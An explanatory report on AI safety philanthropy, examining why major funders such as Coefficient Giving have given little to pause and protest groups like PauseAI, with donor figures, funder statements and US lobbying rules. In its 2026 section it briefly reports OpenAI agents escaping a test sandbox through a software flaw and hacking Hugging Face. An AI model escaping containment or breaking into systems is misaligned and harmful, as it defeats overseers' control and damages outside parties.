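# Why Large AI Safety Funders Have Rarely Paid for Protest Movements and Pause Campaigns

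## Background: the campaigns, the funders and two routes to AI regulation

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. AI companies, universities and governments fund part of the work, and philanthropy funds much of the rest. Most of the philanthropic money comes from a handful of institutions and very wealthy donors, who have spent it on research, on training people for careers in the field and on policy work for officials. Since 2023, campaigns have also emerged that organize protests, write to legislators and demand a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Large funders have given them very little. People who believe the danger is real disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether the funders were right to hold back.

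### What a pause would stop

The "frontier" of AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A company trains one by running enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, on thousands of specialized chips, until the network performs well. A pause would stop new training runs at the frontier, but people could keep using existing systems and most other AI research could continue.

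The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. FLI published it on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Nine days after the letter, FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

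The signers made a democratic argument as well as a technical one. They asked whether humanity should automate all its jobs, or build minds that might replace it, and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab announced a pause. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected signers' views on what should come next in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and the main demand had become regulation. Two years later, FLI went further than a six-month pause with its Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signers by FLI's count. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the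 public strongly supports it.

Pause campaigns usually want the halt written into an international treaty, because a company or country that stopped alone would lose its lead to competitors that continued.

### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after FLI's letter. The group's central demand is a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". The letter inspired that demand, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a late-2025 overview in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. PauseAI is a federation of national and local groups coordinated by an international body, and volunteers do almost all the work. In an undated roadmap, PauseAI counts more than 100 volunteers and more than 2,000 members of its online chat server. Its staff and volunteers write guides to handing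 out flyers, protesting and lobbying, and plan workshops where people write letters urging national politicians to open treaty talks. The Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-compiled, lists a first protest at Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023 and coordinated protests in 13 countries a year later, before an AI summit in Seoul.

PauseAI US is a separate organization and a 501(c)(3), a US charity that can receive tax-deductible donations but can do only limited lobbying. Its leader is Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford, leads PauseAI UK, which has depended on money from the global body, according to a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*. Both leaders come from the established AI safety world and from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to do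 the most good with their money and careers. Elmore has since become a critic of the movement. Her group's demonstrations have often been very small, which she has said is because the people who understand the issue best "tend to not like protesting".

The groups disagree about breaking the law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal. PauseAI US has publicly committed to nonviolence and to obeying the law. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal direct actions. Stop AI practices civil disobedience, and in February 2025 police arrested three of its members, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged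 threat from a man with links to Stop AI. Stop AI denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had never worked with Stop AI.

ControlAI is the most professional of the campaigns and the least like a protest movement. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup that Connor Leahy runs. It buys advertising and lobbies legislators rather than holding demonstrations, so a rule about illegal protest would hardly affect it. It once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit in Britain. According to Transformer, its best-known achievement is persuading British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

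### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the main funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. ControlAI's published plan for winning over legislators includes more than 500 words of criticism of Coefficient Giving. The newsletter Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that FLI supports its publisher, so it has a potential conflict of interest when it covers either.

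The Survival and Flourishing Fund convenes panels to recommend grants, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs its own funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, pools gifts from many donors and makes mostly modest grants, often to individuals or very young projects. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a smaller grant-maker concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring.

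FLI is unusual among these funders because it runs its own campaigns, including open letters, as well as making grants to other organizations. Most of its wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

Because there are so few large funders, a group that Coefficient Giving turns down has few other places to ask for a grant of the same size.

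### Inside and outside strategy

An inside strategy seeks change through experts, officials and company staff, with little public involvement. For example, Transformer credits AI safety advocates working within regulatory bodies with getting transparency requirements and red-teaming into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most AI safety advocacy has used an inside strategy. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, described this advocacy in 2025 as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

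An outside strategy raises public pressure on officials and companies until they find it hard to do nothing. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that a company feels pressure when protesters come back every day and are "actually being annoying".

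The two routes overlap somewhat. Transformer places ControlAI on the inside because it lobbies legislators directly, but ControlAI also advertises to the general public, and a politician who publicly signs its statement is sending a signal to voters too. PauseAI's volunteers pursue both routes, lobbying as well as marching.

Much of the argument for an outside strategy depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or contact officials. In its most recent survey of the British public, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 72 percent would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62 percent in 2023. Those figures measure opinion rather than salience, since a person can sincerely give that answer and never write to a member of parliament or change a vote over AI. Pause campaigners tend to think that they already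 have public opinion on their side but lack salience. Felix de Simone, organizing director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already "broadly popular with the US public" and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, AI agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their closed test environment and reach the open internet. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that the agents then hacked into Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets.

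A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by July 29 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

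The letter did not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the means for one to be in place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. All the labs might be safer if they all slowed down, but each has reason to keep going whatever the others do.

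By September some of the same people wanted to slow down immediately. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). On September 12 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because of the July incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns.

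Amodei distinguished pacing from the pause demanded in 2023, writing that it did not mean halting training. He still thought the earlier proposal had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and a pause would have given them time but nothing useful to do with it. In November he set out principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He shared the pause campaigners' alarm, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

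President Trump refused even the milder request. On September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium the same day, arguing that China would overtake the United States. The next day Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had called for decisive action to slow development, ABC News reported.

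On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026) judged in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation the official American response. It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start".

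This result was uncomfortable for AI safety funders. The heads of the leading labs, who have about as much access to power as an inside strategy could provide, had publicly asked for a slowdown and got a voluntary agreement. Patient work with officials may still turn it into law. But pressure from voters may have been what was missing, and the groups trying to organize it relied largely on volunteers. The public was already worried. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Funding such groups also became riskier during the same weeks, because Trump's officials had begun to attack effective altruism by name and hostile writers such as Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, were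 tracing the money behind calls for a slowdown.

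## What large funders have paid for and what pause campaigns have received

In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion, its largest annual total, to causes including AI, global health, farm animal welfare and housing. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger reported that it spent $157 million on technical AI safety that year, up from $46 million in 2024, across more than 200 grants. Technical AI safety is research into making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they don't. Berger attributed the increase to better AI models, which had made safety experiments more practical. By early 2025 the field had promising lines of research and mainly lacked money and people, so the organization published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process to make decisions faster.

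The total is larger if it includes computer security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and helping new organizations start). According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

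Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on one of these grants, $36 million from Coefficient Giving. Redwood is one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

These totals do not separate out governance and policy, the work closest to campaigning, so they don't show how much went to people who write rules or argue for them. Coefficient Giving does pay for such work. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of its call for AI governance proposals, which closed on January 25, 2026. Some grants are also not public. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field's grant-makers, relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants because its compiler does not know the total of the others. A group's absence from the public list is therefore weak evidence that it received nothing.

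Applicants provide stronger evidence. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told her in 2023 that it would not explore a pause as a policy or subject for advocacy. Open Philanthropy is also not among the main donors disclosed by PauseAI, the international body.

Coefficient Giving has funded activists in other fields, as well as very small projects. In the 2010s it made modest early grants to the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. By Berger's account, these grants made it the movement's biggest funder. Its animal welfare grants have worked largely by getting companies to commit to better conditions for farm animals. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students that grew into MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort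 had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and cohorts now number around 100. So neither the pause groups' small size nor the fact that they campaign can by itself explain why Coefficient Giving stayed away.

### PauseAI's donors

PauseAI has been a registered foundation in the Netherlands since February 2024. It says on its donation page that donations pay for small community projects, volunteer stipends, local chapters, events, software and advertising, and it refers donors to a public list of who gave how much. Its disclosed income from 2023 to December 2025 was about €715,000.

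| Donor | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | about €423,000 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn, an individual donor | €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly, a market research company | €83,000 | 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant program | €46,000 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,500 | 1% |
| Everyone else | about €58,500 | 8% |

PauseAI has depended on a few large donors, although people often describe pause campaigns as living on small donations. Five donors supplied about 92 percent of its income, and a single institute supplied well over half. All other donors together gave about €58,500 over some 32 months, or less than €2,000 a month, and even that sum may include a few gifts of several thousand euros. Many people may well have given to PauseAI, but their small gifts could not have kept it running.

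The claim is partly true, in that PauseAI has had very little money by the standards of its field. FLI is a large funder by any reasonable definition, but its grant of €423,000 over nearly three years is modest for a funder of its size. Apart from FLI's money, PauseAI has relied on unpaid work. Maxime Fournes, now its chief executive, worked full-time for the movement for two years without pay, mostly building up the French chapter. In mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders put its total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000. That is lower than its disclosed income, probably because it had not yet spent everything it had received.

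In October 2026, Coefficient Giving made a general support grant of $22,732,096 to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data and forecasts on AI progress. PauseAI had raised roughly $840,000 in its first two and a half years, through the end of 2025, converted at the year-end rate of about $1.17 to the euro. The Epoch AI grant was about 27 times that amount. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, made in July 2026 to cover computing costs. That is about the same as the budget PauseAI says it has run on since it began.

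The comparison is somewhat unfair to Coefficient Giving, since Epoch AI does a different job. It doesn't lobby or take policy positions, and it employs researchers where PauseAI has volunteers, so their costs would naturally differ. But PauseAI has also received far less than Epoch AI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has a very different donor. The fund gave Epoch AI $646,000 in two grants in 2026, and gave PauseAI a total of €9,500 up to 2025.

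Epoch AI's list also shows that dependence on one donor is common in AI safety. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI nearly $48 million since 2022, well over 90 percent of the donations with listed amounts. The list excludes gifts below $70,000 and fees from clients such as Google DeepMind. By that measure, PauseAI depends less on its largest donor, FLI, which provides 59 percent of its income, but losing that donor could close PauseAI within months.

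Critics of AI safety often start with the wealth of the field as a whole. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the most persistent critics, has mapped the field's money and puts the total at $2.9 billion. This is an opponent's estimate, and it covers the whole field, not just protest. PauseAI's income to the end of 2025 would be about 0.03% of that total.

### The American group and the other campaigns

PauseAI US raises its own money, and its finances are somewhat healthier. Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000, with a staff of three, and aimed to raise $1 million in 2026. She wanted the extra money partly as a reserve and partly to hire.

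She has named FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. On May 12, 2026, FLI published a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026). If the whole grant were for one year, it would cover about 45 percent of the projected budget. That would make FLI the main funder of both organizations, but without a full list of donors, nobody can calculate each funder's share for PauseAI US as precisely as for PauseAI.

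Elmore rejects the idea that her group is unusually bad at raising money. She has argued that its funding is more diverse than that of most effective altruist charities, which she says get all their money from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Epoch AI's figures offer some support for this. But PauseAI US nearly ran out of money in late 2024, after a Survival and Flourishing Fund panel gave it nothing in the fund's main round. It had previously received several "speculation grants", which the fund makes more quickly outside its main rounds. PauseAI US (2024) then told potential donors that it had hardly needed to fundraise until then and had enough money only to the end of the year.

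The small donations that can be traced are useful but fall far short of three salaries. PauseAI US sought $10,000 in one online appeal for software that helps supporters call their representatives and records the calls. The appeal had raised $6,375 from nine people, or about $700 each. The group also entered a 2024 "donation election", in which readers of the Effective Altruism Forum vote on how to divide a pot of money. It ranked well but not high enough to receive a share. Some donors who had read the discussion then gave separately. Elmore thought the effort was worth her time financially, but doubted it had raised much that she would not have received anyway.

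Income figures for ControlAI and Stop AI are harder to find, so the small-donor question can't be settled by looking at either group. ControlAI's advertising campaigns must cost much more than flyers, but that doesn't show whether the money comes from one donor or many. PauseAI's percentages can't be assumed to apply to either group.

Other political advocacy groups were also looking for money. In the United States, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction, which makes it less attractive to many of them. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists PauseAI US as still seeking funds, along with the AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The last three work mainly through legislators and policy experts. Encode, another advocacy group, had received a "fairly large grant" from FLI and a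 smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the guide, and was seeking more. Some of what pause campaigns experience as rejection may therefore reflect a wider shortage of money for political work. But the guide does not include the size of each group's shortfall, and a group with a budget in the millions can also be "actively looking for funding", so a wider shortage can explain only part of the gap.

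### The shortage of 2026

After December 2025, the international body hired a small executive team, put its founder, Joep Meindertsma, on a supervising board, and began turning its national chapters into separate legal entities that raise their own money. These changes made it more professional and more expensive to run.

In mid-2026 PauseAI announced that its money would last until October and gave potential donors three budgets. With $300,000 a year it could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. About $1 million would pay for more regional organizers, a policy director and a full-time fundraiser. About $3.5 million would pay for its first advertising campaigns and roughly ten times as much support for chapters. The largest budget is less than a sixth of the October grant to Epoch AI. October has passed, and it is unclear whether a large donor came forward or PauseAI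 had to cut back.

PauseAI UK ran short of money earlier. It costs around £100,000 a year to run. The international body had paid all its staff and other expenses, so until 2026 most of its money presumably came indirectly from the same few donors. That support was due to end in June. An appeal to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum brought in about £5,000. In a later appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, PauseAI UK reported raising about £13,000 from individual donors and community members over two months. It then had enough money left for around three months at its lowest level of spending.

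At that pace the British group would raise £78,000 a year, more than three-quarters of its budget. This is the best evidence that a pause campaign might support itself on individual gifts, but the gifts came in an emergency. Supporters tend to give when an organization is about to close, and many will not give again two months later. The French chapter has more of a track record. It has over a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, and PauseAI describes it as the first chapter to support itself. Even so, individual support can come from a single donor, as when a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, paid for PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026.

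Newer groups have set out to build a base of small donors from the start. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Its ultimate aim is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. In August, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as executive director. The group has a charitable arm for public education and recruiting volunteers, and a 501(c)(4) arm for candidate work that the charity may not legally fund. It asks for small recurring gifts to broaden its donor base, and for large multi-year commitments to help pay for staff and bigger programs. Seeking both is probably realistic, because the people who train and coordinate volunteers usually need a salary.

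*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on November 25, surveys grassroots AI safety groups. The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates thinks these groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, both as charities and as 501(c)(4)s, and need money within weeks rather than months. Gates also thinks that groups short of money become timid and miss chances to achieve something ambitious. Gates founded one of the groups and so is not a neutral judge, but publicly available funding figures support the basic comparison, at least for the PauseAI groups.

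### Money from AI company shares

In September 2026 Berger projected that wealth from AI would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five more Gates Foundations. Stan noted that the figure came from a model and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. The projection also covers all kinds of giving, from medical research to the arts, so AI safety would get only part of the money.

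Much of the new money would pass through existing institutions. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient Giving, "a favorite of Anthropic executives", and the new OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels expected. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. If most new donors follow its advice, pause campaigns won't benefit unless that advice changes. The OpenAI Foundation is unlikely to fund protests outside OpenAI's offices because it is part of the OpenAI group.

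Anthropic has since gone public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), drafted for a strategy meeting in October and published on November 26, mentions the listing as one of the things that had changed in between. There is little sign so far that the proceeds have reached grassroots groups, and Gates was still describing an urgent shortage on November 25. Timing may be part of the reason, because employees of a newly listed company commonly have to wait several months before they can sell their shares.

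When people at AI companies can sell their shares, some groups will have to decide whose money to accept. Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of the leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. The rule keeps the group at some distance from the people it wants to regulate, but it also means turning away the largest fortunes.

The new money could also disappear quickly. Chen asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and thought the true figure was higher. Chen suspects that existing funders such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit old and new donors together. If a pause campaign took such money and succeeded in halting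 frontier training, it would probably lower the price of the shares that funded it.

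## The reasons large funders give, and the motives others ascribe to them

Large funders have published very little about protest groups. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund appear to have published no statement about protest or pause advocacy in 2025 or 2026. Funders have described their grantmaking in general terms, issued calls for proposals and sent rejection letters, and Dustin Moskovitz has explained at some length how he thinks about his own giving. Other accounts of their motives are inference, much of it by people whom these funders turned down.

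### What the funders have said

The fullest account comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance and policy team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In late 2024, he used *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, to try to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, for a wide variety of reasons, so outsiders could not infer its reason from a refusal. He said most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

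Muehlhauser's team often thought a project was good and important but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another funder would suit it better. Some policy groups outside the United States do better with local money, and some groups prefer a funder without ties to AI companies. A group that pickets AI companies might well have that preference, but Muehlhauser didn't mention protest groups, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US did approach Open Philanthropy.

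One of his reasons, which bears directly on campaigns, was that Open Philanthropy was very unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying, when the worst might happen and what would help. So it had spent most of its money in the field on developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than on advocacy for specific measures. This makes sense for a funder that expects to learn more before it has to choose, because a trained researcher or a good dataset is useful under many policies, while a campaign for a pause is useful only if a pause, or something close to it, is a good idea. Elmore draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, and regards a pause as the sensible next step for people who don't know what they are doing with a powerful technology. They also disagree about how much time there is, which matters because money spent on learning is worth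 much less if the dangerous systems arrive before anyone can use the lessons.

Muehlhauser wrote that the frontier AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate and that people criticized the companies too rarely. He wanted substantial regulation, and said that groups funded on his team's advice regularly advocated policies that nearly all the companies seemed to oppose.

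In a later post, which he described as his personal view, Muehlhauser called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would really reduce the risk. He wanted people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to argue it loudly and repeatedly. Yet he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies. Public argument, he wrote, "may be necessary, but it's far from sufficient". His examples are real, but they are weak evidence about what public campaigning could do. The field had paid for so little of it that inside work would have produced most of the results even if campaigning were effective.

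Another Open Philanthropy official has commented on protest itself, though only in connection with training programs. Leaders of AI Safety Camp, which helps people start research in the field, had taken part in Stop AI's protests, and a forum user argued that it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team replied that the protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it. The team head also thought it "quite unlikely" that leaders' involvement in protests would on its own weigh significantly in a decision about a talent program. This is some evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy blacklisted protesters, but it doesn't show that the organization would have paid for a protest.

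Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, named six subjects: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Public campaigning was not among them, although the organization would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. Its initial grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it thought that other funders should ideally support anything smaller. PauseAI's international body had spent less than $600,000 in about three years, so its size alone put it below the usual minimum, but PauseAI US was above it, with a projected annual budget of $440,000. Coefficient Giving also set a higher standard for unrestricted support, which campaigns need most, than for particular projects.

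Its capacity-building program pays for communication, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers, describes as evidence-based discussion of advanced AI in text, video or audio "with a specific educational goal in mind". A documentary about AI risk would fit that description much more easily than a protest march.

In July 2026 Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took over Coefficient Giving's US AI policy work. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he said philanthropy's role includes keeping a stock of carefully tested policy ideas and bringing thoughtful people together to debate the tradeoffs. This is an inside strategy, though he didn't criticize other kinds. Two months later Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious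 AI safety organizations. The governance call had generally discouraged new organizations with broad aims, so founders may now find it easier to propose a campaign group, but the invitation doesn't guarantee funding for one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund would find it harder to have an official view of protest, because its recommenders change with every round. The panel that gave PauseAI US nothing in 2024 was making its own judgment, and a different panel might decide otherwise. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with six recommenders judging the main track and three judging each of the smaller tracks on freedom and fairness. Its separate climate round welcomed policy advocacy. The fund had no category for AI protest, though campaign groups with charitable status could apply to the main round. Longview has said that it supported US policy advocacy in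 2025 and considers the area underfunded.

### What Good Ventures will pay for

Coefficient Giving mostly recommends grants, and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, decides whether to make them. According to Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, Good Ventures used to approve almost everything Coefficient Giving recommended. That changed in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one field. It said its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not the staff of Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

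The announcement didn't list the sub-causes. Benjamin Todd, who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave his own list in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can have experiences, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning from which much of AI safety grew. He guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round.

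Todd's list doesn't include protest groups or pause campaigns. He does mention political campaigns, because foundations can't contribute to them, but that rule concerns candidates for office. Open Philanthropy told Elmore in 2023 that it would not explore a pause, so the withdrawal announced in 2024 can't explain the original refusal. Moskovitz's reasons for the withdrawal may help explain why nothing changed afterward.

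Moskovitz gave those reasons in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger's Effective Altruism Forum post about the decision. He complained that readers kept reducing his explanation to "PR risk". Each grant also took "energy, attention, stress, political influence", he wrote, and he had less of these than of money. For example, he was anxious about retribution for his political work that year. He could not know all the grantees, yet felt he couldn't escape responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise". He also wanted "agency over our grants" and was tired of waking up to find that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

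Nobody has reported him saying this about protest groups, but his reasoning would apply especially strongly to them. A protest movement has many chapters and volunteers who speak in its name, and a donor can't know them all, so it is much harder to take responsibility for than a think tank with twenty employees.

When Good Ventures doesn't want to make a grant, its adviser, Open Philanthropy, can recommend it to other donors. Muehlhauser said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. They turned down most individual recommendations, but the recommended groups often got funded anyway. Habryka, whose organization had lost Good Ventures' support for much of its work, estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced.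 Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy.

Habryka also suspected that the staff would misjudge work on which Good Ventures had strong opinions, because an adviser can't keep disagreeing with its main client. Moskovitz seemed to accept part of this. He trusted Habryka's account of how people felt, and wrote that his decisions had in practice had "a chilling effect" that he had not intended and would try to reduce. Applicants can't easily tell whether the adviser disliked their project or expected the client to dislike it.

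Good Ventures loosened these limits in October 2025. It became open again to work on digital minds and willing to consider, case by case, more right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas. The update did not mention pause campaigns.

### What US law allows

Tax law gives American funders a more concrete reason for caution. By default, a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only as an insubstantial part of its activities, and nobody has precisely defined "insubstantial". Most charities can instead file a short form to elect the expenditure test, which sets a limit in dollars.

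The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable work in a year. It can spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything beyond that, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year may spend $175,000 on lobbying, of which at most a quarter, $43,750, may go to urging the public to lobby. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds either one by more than half over a four-year period.

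This test counts only spending, so unpaid volunteers can call their representatives without using up any of the allowance. If PauseAI US elected the test and spent its projected $440,000, it could spend up to $88,000 of that on lobbying, including up to $22,000 on appeals to the public. The three salaries it budgeted for in 2024 average roughly $88,000, so one full-time lobbyist would take up nearly the whole allowance.

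However, much of what people call lobbying falls outside the legal definition. Direct lobbying means communicating with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps write legislation. The message must refer to specific legislation and take a position on it. Grassroots lobbying is a message to the public that meets both conditions and also encourages people to contact legislators about the legislation.

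A march outside Google DeepMind's offices with signs reading "Pause AI" does not count as lobbying, because the signs name no legislation and the march is aimed at a company rather than legislators. It would become grassroots lobbying if the organizers told the crowd to phone their senators in support of a particular bill. A sufficiently specific proposal counts as legislation even before anyone introduces it as a bill.

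Under the lobbying rules, a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representatives start negotiating it. Nobody is yet negotiating a treaty to pause AI, so PauseAI US can call for one in general terms without using any of its lobbying allowance. If talks began, the same demand could count as lobbying. Asking senators to pass a resolution in favor of talks would count even now.

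Tax law is harsher on groups that plan to break the law. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused an antiwar organization tax exemption, both as a charity and as a 501(c)(4). The organization's main activity was holding demonstrations at which it urged people to violate local ordinances. The ruling would be a serious obstacle for Stop AI but not for PauseAI US, which has committed to obeying the law.

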